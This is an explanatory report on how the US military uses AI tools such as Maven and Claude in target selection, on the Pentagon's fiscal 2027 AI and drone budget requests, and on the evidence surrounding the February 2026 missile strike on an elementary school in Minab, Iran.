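# The Pentagon's growing investment in AI after the targeting errors of 2026

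## How the US military selects targets and where AI enters

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile destroyed a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Unnamed US officials have told several news organisations that the missile was American. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that the Pentagon had not yet released the findings of its investigation. The Pentagon confirms that its forces were using AI software to help select targets in the campaign, and it has kept expanding its use of AI since. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies that may supply advanced AI models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. *AI military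 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered a congressional hearing on 16 September at which witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

Operation Epic Fury is the US name for the air and missile campaign that began that day, alongside an Israeli one. Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, ran the US campaign. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kane and Chaudhry. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These included over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites. More than three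 months into the war, a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* described something like a ceasefire that both sides kept testing. The war had not ended by late November, when Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

### The steps of a planned strike

Much of the public argument about Minab has been about whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) criticises that question as too narrow, because the software is part of a larger targeting process and not a separate source of error. US joint doctrine, the manuals shared by all the armed services, distinguishes deliberate targeting, for targets that staff know about in advance, from dynamic targeting, for those identified too late to include in the plan. A fixed building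 normally falls under deliberate targeting, and its file should pass several checks before anyone fires.

The process starts with a database of thousands of potential enemy locations, kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Each location has a reference number, known as a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency is responsible for keeping the information under that number current. These details come from The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a March report based on interviews with more than a dozen unnamed people in the United States and Israel. Intelligence analysts look at images and reports and record what is at each location. They draw on datasets that go back years, a US defence official told the newspaper, and they may not notice or document a change on the ground. Software can go through far more satellite images, radar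 signals and intercepted communications than any team of analysts could, and flag items for a person to look at. It only helps with an old entry if someone directs it to check that entry again.

Analysts then build a file on each place US forces might strike, covering what it is, how the enemy uses it, its exact location and what a strike would achieve. Software now does much of this work. During planning for the Iran campaign, according to The Washington Post, Maven (the Pentagon's main targeting software, built by the data-analysis company Palantir) suggested targets, provided precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Targets also came from lists the United States had been drawing up for decades for a possible war with Iran. Israeli intelligence supplied many locations, and staff added hundreds more targets in the last weeks before the attack. People must vet and approve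 each target, whatever its origin.

Target validation is the check that a place matches its description in the target file and that US forces may lawfully attack it. Doing this properly takes time because analysts have to consult recent evidence. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older Iranian targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Central Command declined to comment on the school strike while the investigation was open. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI for combat, told the newspaper that the biggest challenge with Maven had always been supplying it with current and accurate data. A program can compare a target entry with recent imagery if it has that imagery. Without it, the program can still rank a ten-year-old entry as easily as a new one, and the ranking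 may not show the entry's age.

Staff also check the target against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as schools and hospitals that forces may not attack unless their status changes. They estimate how many civilians the strike would probably kill or injure, given the weapon, the building and the people likely to be in or near it. The commander needs that estimate to judge whether the expected harm is excessive relative to the military gain. Software suits both checks, since the first mostly involves looking up coordinates and the second modelling blast and population. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists weighing expected civilian harm among the decisions militaries are now bringing AI into.

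It is hard to tell how far that applies to Epic Fury. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), given to a House subcommittee in May by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes Maven's part in the campaign but mentions neither check. The Washington Post's account does not cover them either. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get AI tools with features to prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them. In any case, both checks depend on someone having identified the building correctly. If the file describes a school as a warehouse and the register omits the school, the look-up finds no conflict, and the estimate covers a few warehouse workers instead of several classes of children.

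Planners next match the target to a weapon and a unit that can deliver it. According to Klare, Stanley said at a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use. A commander can pick a target and then a strike package by clicking on a screen.

Legal advisers review the target and a commander approves it. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that approval usually comes from a three-star general or admiral, or from someone higher if the target is sensitive. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was referring to this stage when he said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Software affects what those humans see before they decide. ABC 17 News describes a demonstration in which Stanley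 showed Maven identifying potential targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. An officer at the end of that workflow has to rely on the people and programs that compiled the target's file for much of what it contains.

A ship, aircraft or ground unit then carries out the strike. Afterwards, analysts study images and reports to work out what the weapon did and whether the target needs hitting again. According to Klare, Maven can also review damage reports and produce target lists for the next round of strikes within minutes. Lewis is more worried about this stage than about who or what makes the decision. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. If analysts ask only whether the building came down, they will record a hit on a wrongly identified building as a success.

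Officials have given several figures for how much time the software saves, but they measure different things. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had cut "targeting timelines from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Cooper said AI tools could turn "processes" that once took hours or days into seconds, which may refer to a single data search rather than the whole path from database to strike. None of the officials said how much time was left for validation.

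### What Maven does, and what Claude added

Project Maven began in 2017 under Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary. According to RTÉ, he feared that the United States was falling behind China in AI. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, so the project's engineers built computer-vision models to alert them when something of interest appeared. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's involvement in the project. Palantir has since developed the technology into the much broader Maven Smart System.

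The current system combines data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Stanley said at the Palantir conference that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this. In his statement to Congress, he said the system has more than 50,000 users, from units in the field up to the President, and that daily AI data consumption has risen eightfold. The Pentagon is now making Maven a program of record, which gives it formal status and its own place in the long-term budget.

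Maven does not approve strikes, according to the Pentagon, and it cannot make up for information that nobody has collected, as Shanahan pointed out. It also does not determine whether destroying more targets advances the war's aims. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that commanders are using such systems mainly to generate as many valuable military targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. O'Connor, citing the news site Axios, also reports that by July Cooper was telling the White House and the Pentagon that US forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran.

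Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, became part of Maven in late 2024. Until a few years ago, a guest explains in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare*, engineers trained each of the military's AI models on specific data for a specific task. A language model takes instructions in ordinary words and can work across many kinds of material. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes or senior commanders, and to rank them by strategic importance. Two people familiar with its use told The Washington Post that the combined system had turned weeks of battle planning into work done during operations.

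Published accounts differ on how Maven and Claude divided the work. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by an international relations scholar and former Navy intelligence officer, describes Maven's own algorithms finding potential targets in satellite and other data, and Claude helping planners sort and prioritise them. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven both to generate the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day and to prioritise them. The difference matters for any inquiry into an error, because a model that helps generate the target list can add a wrong target to it as well as rank one too high.

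Official statements do not resolve this. Cooper spoke only of "a variety of advanced AI tools", Stanley did not mention Claude in testimony, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to The Washington Post. After Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, the Pentagon barred the company and turned to OpenAI and others.

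### Decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and chatbots

Maven, which includes Claude, is a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends but leaves the decision to strike to a person. Lavender and Gospel, which Israeli forces used to find targets in Gaza, are also decision-support systems, according to Georgia Tech. Most of the military AI used in the recent Middle Eastern wars is of this type.

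An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some weapons had part of this ability long before modern AI. Nineteenth-century naval mines exploded on contact, and the US Patriot air defence system has long had a fully automatic mode. In Ukraine, some drones use AI to find their own targets when jamming cuts the link to the operator. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain" and AI that controls it. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

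The distinction also determines which rules apply. Directive 3000.09, the policy at the centre of NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, governs how the Pentagon tests and deploys autonomous weapons, but not software that draws up target lists for people to approve. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says this would be a "big change".

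The general chatbots that analysts use are neither weapons nor targeting systems. Stanley told Congress that by May, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's official platform for such tools, had more than 1.2 million users, and staff had used it to deploy over 60,000 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user). His examples include searching the US Code (federal statutes) and giving real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict.

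The categories describe how people use the software, and the same language model can fall into more than one. An analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise reports about a building and pastes the answer into an intelligence assessment has used AI in the first step of targeting without opening Maven. Officers who later read the assessment may be unable to tell which sentences came from the model.

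## What the Pentagon is investing in and how much

The Pentagon funds targeting software, autonomous weapons and office chatbots from different parts of its budget, but people often lump them together as "AI spending" and confuse the money the Pentagon has requested with the money Congress has provided. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and the command systems connected to it, and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Both requests are for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. By early December, Congress had not passed a full-year budget that included either sum.

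### What counts as investment

"Investment" can refer to any stage of the budget process. First the President sends Congress a request. Congress then passes an authorisation act, which sets policy and recommends amounts, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. Most Pentagon appropriations are discretionary, meaning that Congress decides on them every year. For 2027 the administration also asked for $350 billion in "mandatory" funding, a one-off sum that would come from a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority.

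Once the Pentagon has the money, it obligates it by signing contracts or making other binding commitments, and pays the bills later. Obligating the money can be slow. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the government had obligated only 50 percent of the funds from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. Final spending is also hard to check. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has just failed its ninth audit and hopes to have clean books in 2028.

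News about contracts usually gives the ceiling, the most the government may order, but it can order much less. Other commitments have no price when officials announce them. A new command or a change in a programme's status may cost little in its first year but gives the programme a claim on later budgets.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for drones and autonomy founded in 2025, shows how much the total depends on what counts as investment. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, an increase of more than 24,000 percent. In November, Senate appropriators proposed an extra $3 billion for it in the regular budget. A journalist could therefore cite an official document for an "investment" of $226 million, $3 billion or $54.6 billion in this one group, although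 it has received only the $226 million.

### The fiscal 2027 request

The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the President's budget, puts the total request at $1.5 trillion. The Pentagon's share is $1.45 trillion, 44 percent more than in fiscal 2026, and most of the rest is for defence work in other departments. The table lists the AI and drone items from the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon. The last column comes from the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

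| Item | Request for fiscal 2027 | Part that needs a reconciliation bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI and connected command systems, total | $58.5 billion | at least $46.0 billion |
| – Computing (the "AI Arsenal") | $46.0 billion | $46.0 billion |
| – Adding AI to existing systems and office work | $6.8 billion | unclear |
| – Maven and the Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | none listed |
| – AI research and development | $2.2 billion | unclear |
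| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | $39.2 billion |
| Defences against drones | $20.6 billion | $14.4 billion |

Targeting software is a small part of this. Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another system for coordinating strikes, together account for $2.3 billion, about 4 percent of the AI total. Nearly four-fifths would go on computing. The Pentagon wants to own supercomputers in hardened data centres and rent extra commercial capacity when it needs more. Its offices now buy clusters of AI chips separately, which the mandatory overview calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". The plan has three tiers: a central core for training models, regional centres alongside the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in each part of the world), and container-sized units for forces in the field.

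Some of the other 96 percent may also support targeting. A regional data centre next to Central Command could run Maven one hour and a logistics program the next, and the budget documents do not divide the computing money by use. They also list $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", but the details are classified. The full cost of AI-assisted targeting is therefore probably higher than the $2.3 billion that the Pentagon has labelled for these two systems.

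The drone figures have the opposite problem, since much of the money isn't for AI. The Secretary's "Drone Dominance" initiative accounts for $53.6 billion of the mandatory request:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles
- $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones, including protection for more than 250 sites
- $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of container platforms
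- $4.5 billion for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and support

Only the $4.5 billion item is mainly about autonomy as a technology. The first item covers drones flown by remote control as well as drones that may use AI to navigate or find targets. The autonomous warfare group's $54.6 billion is probably mostly the same $53.6 billion under another name, since the amounts are so close. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, gives a total of more than $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, three times the 2026 level. That total matches the last two rows of the table, which already include Drone Dominance, so adding the initiative separately would count it twice.

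Office tools are the hardest part to price. The overview book lists GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, among its AI investments, but the four AI items above do not include a separate amount for it. User numbers are available, but they are very little help in estimating cost. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a House hearing in the spring that the platform had attracted 1.4 million people in five months, and that only 80,000 in the whole Pentagon had used AI before (Rev, *Military Innovation Hearing*).

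Adding the AI, autonomy and counter-drone totals gives about $133 billion. Roughly three-quarters of that depends on the reconciliation bill.

### Maven's status and Palantir's contracts

In a memo dated 9 March, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) is based on a leaked copy of the memo. CJADC2, or Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers across the armed services. Several commands confirmed to DefenseScoop they had received the memo, but the Pentagon would not discuss the details, citing operational security. Stanley later told Congress that his office was turning Maven into a department-wide programme.

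The new status puts Maven in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg wrote that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). Every combatant command was already using the system. According to the Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, the change also secures long-term funding for Palantir.

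Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop she thought the money mattered less than the Pentagon's need to signal to the armed services that it was time to organise training and maintenance, which they tend not to do until something becomes a program of record. She also thought that Maven had grown so quickly because it had so little structure, and worried that the new status might slow it down. A former senior defence official said that if Maven becomes the main platform for CJADC2, it could lock the military into Palantir's products for a decade.

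The memo set almost two dozen tasks, due by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), they included moving Maven's administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to Stanley's office. The Pentagon also had to move all Maven contracts to an existing Army agreement with the company. It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished on time.

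The Pentagon signed Palantir's main Maven contract in May 2024, before the war, with a ceiling of $480 million over five years, initially to serve five commands. In May 2025 it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, saying it expected more demand. The 2027 request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network is $2.3 billion, more in a single year than the contract's entire ceiling. Palantir would not receive all of that money, since some will go to the other system and some may go to computing and staff.

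### The AI strategy, the laboratories and the new command

On 12 January 2026, almost seven weeks before the war, the Pentagon released its AI Acceleration Strategy. The wider aim, according to the 2027 budget, is to make the Pentagon an "AI-first" organisation. Some of the strategy's most important measures cost almost nothing. Kane and Chaudhry write that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any testing, contracting or hiring requirement not set by statute. The strategy also directs the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release.

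The strategy also launched seven "pace-setting projects", short programmes meant to show quick results. The mandatory request contains $500 million for such projects, including AI for intelligence reporting, cyber operations and maintenance. The first demonstrations were due in July, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

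The White House added its own instructions in June. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) counts two directives issued within two weeks among the most ambitious on AI in American history. One of them, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June, kept the one-month target for adopting new models. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry found that it neither directed funding for that work nor put an office in charge of it.

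The agreements with AI laboratories are similarly hard to value. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract after its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Michael told the House hearing that the Pentagon had since signed agreements with "virtually all" the leading American AI companies to put their products on classified systems, but he gave no amounts in his opening statement. Stanley told the same hearing that the Pentagon should use what companies have built rather than try to outspend them, because AI laboratories raised over $120 billion in 2025 and the industry spent more than $400 billion on infrastructure. By that reasoning, a fairly cheap agreement could change military practice more than an expensive research programme.

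In April Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the House Armed Services Committee that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, a headquarters beneath an existing combatant command. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises defence contractors, saw the announcement as a sign of how central drones had become to the 2027 budget. The planned command is separate from the existing autonomous warfare group. A command would normally organise and direct forces, whereas the group has mostly looked for technology to buy.

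### Before and after 28 February

Critics and news reports sometimes say that the Pentagon expanded its use of AI "despite" its targeting errors. Checking this requires separating the decisions it made before the strike on the school in Minab from those it made afterward.

| Date | Commitment | Amount | Stated reason or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Palantir contract for Maven | ceiling of $480 million | Service to five commands |
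| May 2025 | Higher ceiling on the same contract | nearly $1.3 billion | Expected demand |
| 2025 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 | Drones and autonomy |
| About December 2025 | GenAI.mil | no separate figure | AI tools for all staff |
| 12 January 2026 | AI Acceleration Strategy | no total | Faster adoption |
| **28 February 2026** | **War begins; strike on the Minab school** | | |
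| 9 March 2026 | Order to make Maven a program of record | none in the order | Stable funding, faster decisions |
| April 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | $58.5 billion for AI, $54 billion for autonomous systems | Rivalry with China, "recent conflicts" |
| April 2026 | Plan for an autonomous warfare command | no figure announced | Drones in future wars |
| 1 May 2026 | Eight AI suppliers on the most secret networks, up from one | no total | Dispute with Anthropic |
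| 5 June 2026 | Presidential memorandum on military AI | no money for assurance | Rapid deployment |

Much of the expansion was under way before the Minab strike. Palantir's contract ceiling had nearly tripled, the autonomous warfare group already existed, and the January strategy had set the 30-day target. Virginia Burger, a defence analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that she had expected Maven's new status because of the earlier contract increases. Katrina Manson, author of a book about Project Maven, said the new status confirmed "things that were already happening", though the administration clearly wanted to go much faster. Palantir said in 2024 that Maven had become a program of record at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2023. The April budget request came out after the strike, but the Pentagon takes many months to prepare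 a budget, and officials had probably settled most of the large items before the war.

Feinberg's memo is the best evidence on the other side. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that he issued it nine days after the strike, while the military was still investigating. Three days before the memo, Reuters had reported, citing unnamed sources, that US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. It is hard to believe that the Pentagon's second-highest official knew less than Reuters did. He gave Maven permanent status when he could have waited for the findings. But it seems unlikely that his staff drew up two dozen detailed tasks from nothing in nine days. The passages DefenseScoop published are about command and control and "decision advantage", and they mention neither the strike nor Iran.

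Officials later cited the war as a reason to spend more. Stanley told the House hearing that Maven and its companion data platform had made the scale of the strikes on Iran possible, and he presented the January strategy as a way to repeat that success elsewhere. He also said Iranian drones and missiles had hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and used this to argue for the AI Arsenal. His opening statement did not mention the school. On drones, the mandatory overview refers to "lessons learned from recent conflicts" without naming the conflicts, and a Pentagon official defending the request to DefenseScoop talked about Ukraine.

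The Pentagon continued investing in AI after it knew about the strike. There is much less evidence that officials studied the error and decided to expand anyway, because no published document shows them weighing it. The Pentagon's AI plans and institutions have grown, but its AI funding for 2027 has not yet.

### What Congress had approved by December

The House passed its annual defence authorisation bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats opposed it mainly because of the Iran war, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. An authorisation bill can attach conditions to how the Pentagon uses AI, and the House committee has proposed some, but it does not provide money.

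By 11 August, three of the four congressional committees that review the request had written their versions (McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*). With the new fiscal year approaching, Congress passed a stopgap law at the start of September that froze Pentagon spending levels through 11 December and put the larger request on hold (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). A stopgap extends only the regular annual budget, so programmes that relied on reconciliation money in 2026 get nothing new from it. This was one of the Senate committee's objections to funding the military through reconciliation.

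The committee released its own bill in November. *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), which is still marked as a draft, would provide nearly $1.1 trillion, including almost $69 billion that the administration had wanted as mandatory funding. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter among the items moved into the bill. That leaves about $13 billion of the $69 billion for everything else, so the committee can have moved only a fraction of the $46 billion for AI computing. The autonomous warfare group would get its extra $3 billion, less than 6 percent of the Drone Dominance request, and a task force on defence against drones would get an additional $2 billion.

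The committee objected to paying for permanent needs with one-off money, not to military AI. It criticised the Pentagon for buying innovative technology too slowly and said that operations in 2026 had exposed the problem. But unless the reconciliation bill passes, the effect on the AI Arsenal may be the same as a cut.

That looked unlikely by late November. *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Republicans had put only $60 billion for defence in their July reconciliation plan, which the House adopted by two votes, and that the Senate did not vote on one before the midterm elections. On 12 November Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took control of Congress in January. Hegseth called that sum the minimum, according to *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026), although some Pentagon officials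 were reportedly already working with committees on a smaller budget. CBS News reported that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said on 18 November that it was an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", but thought a smaller one might still cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. By December the White House was looking for another approach, according to Aviation Week's *Trump Administration Shifts Defense Budget Tactic Given Midterm Votes*.

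If reconciliation fails, the Pentagon will lose most of the money it wanted for data centres and drones. Maven is safer because its $2.3 billion request is not listed among the mandatory items, so it seems to be part of the regular budget. The Pentagon can also keep ordering under the existing contracts in the meantime.

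## The school strike in Minab and the near-boarding of a Chinese ship

Critics of this spending point mainly to two errors from the first months of the war. At Minab, missiles hit an elementary school that US forces had apparently mistaken for part of a naval base. That spring, US forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report written with a chatbot's help wrongly described its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Outsiders can check much of the Minab story using satellite images, videos and lists of the dead, but the story of the ship rests entirely on what anonymous sources told CNN.

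The Pentagon has officially confirmed very little about either case. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, notes that by June the United States had not admitted harming civilians at Minab. It had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Iranian force that reports directly to the supreme leader. Hegseth announced an investigation in March, and in May Cooper called it "complex" and promised to publish the findings, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article on a partisan site that relays reporting by larger outlets. Almost everything else about how the mistake happened comes from anonymous officials.

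The facts of the strike on a sports hall in Lamerd, another town in southern Iran, are disputed, and nobody has established that AI had any part in it. The strike therefore isn't evidence for or against the Pentagon's AI programmes.

### The school and the base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on the same block as IRGC navy buildings. It taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, and more boys than girls died there, although news reports usually call it a girls' school.

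The school building used to belong to the base, and old satellite images that anyone can view show how the two were separated. The New York Times (2026) found that a barrier between them went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and notes an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from 2017. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, a Reuters report (Ali and Stewart, 2026), used archived copies of the school's website to place the school beside the IRGC compound.

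New walls also cut off a clinic on the same site from the surrounding buildings in 2022, according to the Post's analysis. Airwars records that the missiles on 28 February also hit a pharmacy next to the school. US planners may therefore have missed two changes to the same block, about six years apart.

Officials briefed on the military inquiry told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school, but they could not say when it became one. It is also unclear how active the base was. Minab's mayor has said that the military left about fifteen years ago, while Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, thought the remaining work there was probably administrative. If the mayor is right, the information about the base was out of date too.

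### The morning of 28 February

US officials said the US and Israeli air strikes began at 9:45 a.m. Iranian time. It was a Saturday, which is a working day in Iran, and children were in class. When news of the war reached the school, the staff decided to close it and began phoning parents. Many parents later told Iranian media that they had half an hour or less between the first call and the strike on the school. Zahra, an eleven-year-old survivor, told the news site Etemad Online that teachers came out of a meeting and dismissed the class, and that a counsellor said war had started. She was still in the classroom when the first missile hit.

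Accounts of when the strike happened differ. Amnesty International cites the governor of Hormozgan province, who put it at 10:45. An injured teacher, Fooziyeh Zakeri, remembered it as around 11:16, Etemad Online reported 11:20, and The New York Times found that the first social media posts appeared shortly after 11:30. Forensic Architecture later reconstructed the strike and put it at about 11:22, so the governor's time was probably about half an hour too early.

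Most accounts describe two missiles. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three attacks on the school, but later investigations found evidence of only two impacts. Accounts of the time between them differ. Zakeri said that the first missile hit the school steps and the second hit the building less than a minute later, and Zahra remembered a gap of a few seconds. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal moved a group of pupils to the prayer room and phoned their parents before the second missile struck that room, which would have taken several minutes.

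Two missiles a few seconds apart suggest a single planned salvo against one building, while a long pause would raise the question of whether someone chose to fire again at a place where people were sheltering. Forensic Architecture, whose timings support the shorter interval, counted nine strikes on the block within about a minute and a half. The school was the fourth building hit.

The base came under fire again about two hours after the first strikes, according to The New York Times, or closer to three, according to later reconstructions. Forensic Architecture argues that US forces could have recognised their mistake before the second strikes, because Iranian media had begun reporting on the school. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Central Command was reading those reports.

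### Evidence for an American missile

On 8 March, Iran's semi-official Mehr News Agency uploaded a video of a missile coming down in Minab. The New York Times verified the video and identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile that only the United States uses among the countries in the war. Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public material, also found evidence of a Tomahawk, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*.

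The video shows a missile hitting the naval base, not the school. Three other facts suggest that an American missile also hit the school. The damage to the school was typical of a precision weapon, it happened at about the same time as the strikes on the base, and the building had once been part of that base. Together, these facts are strong evidence even without help from officials.

After a strike, military analysts carry out a "battle damage assessment", first checking whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did. Three sources told CNN that analysts had finished the first two stages within a week and that the results also indicated US responsibility (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). A US official said in an Associated Press reconstruction, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July, that the military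 had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school.

### The number of dead

Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180, partly because some count only pupils. Early reports relied on Iranian officials, whose numbers changed from day to day. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR story from 11 March, reports at least 165 civilian deaths.

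| Date | Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iran's education ministry, cited by Airwars | 149 students |
| 11 March | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, cited by Ali and Stewart | 150 students |
| 11 March | OPB | at least 165 civilians |
| 11 March | Iranian officials, cited by The New York Times | at least 175, most of them children |
| 9 April | Prosecutor of Minab County, cited by Airwars | 156, including 120 students |
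| July | Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| 8 October | Airwars | at least 157, including 123 children |

The prosecutor's April count, the most detailed, consists of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 female teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic and a six-month-old fetus. It replaced an earlier official total of 168 dead. The state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults probably comes from confusion about that earlier total, which included adults.

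Airwars does not accept a government's count without independent confirmation. Its researchers searched news reports, interviews and social media for each person on the prosecutor's list, and at first could confirm only 152 deaths. By October they had raised their minimum to 157, all identified by name. They also record at least 95 people injured. The close match between the two counts is a good reason to trust them. Another is that an Iranian prosecutor lowered the toll, since the Iranian government had no obvious motive to make the attack look less deadly.

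Some of the confusion was unavoidable. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. Iran had also shut down the internet on the day of the attack, which kept Amnesty International from speaking directly to witnesses and victims' families.

### From blaming Iran to blaming old data

US officials at first said only that the military was looking into reports of civilian harm. Within a week, Reuters reported that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, but this was not yet the general view. On 7 March, Human Rights Watch (2026) still asked both the United States and Israel to examine whether they had carried out the attack.

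That same day, with Hegseth beside him, Trump told reporters on Air Force One, "In my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran." He argued that Iranian munitions were inaccurate. The Mehr video appeared the next day. On 9 March a reporter asked Trump why he was the only official in his administration blaming Iran, and he said he didn't know enough about it. He suggested, wrongly, that Iran might have Tomahawks too, and said he would accept the results of the inquiry. On 10 March, Hegseth alleged at a briefing that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. The Guardian found no sign that the Minab school had any military use.

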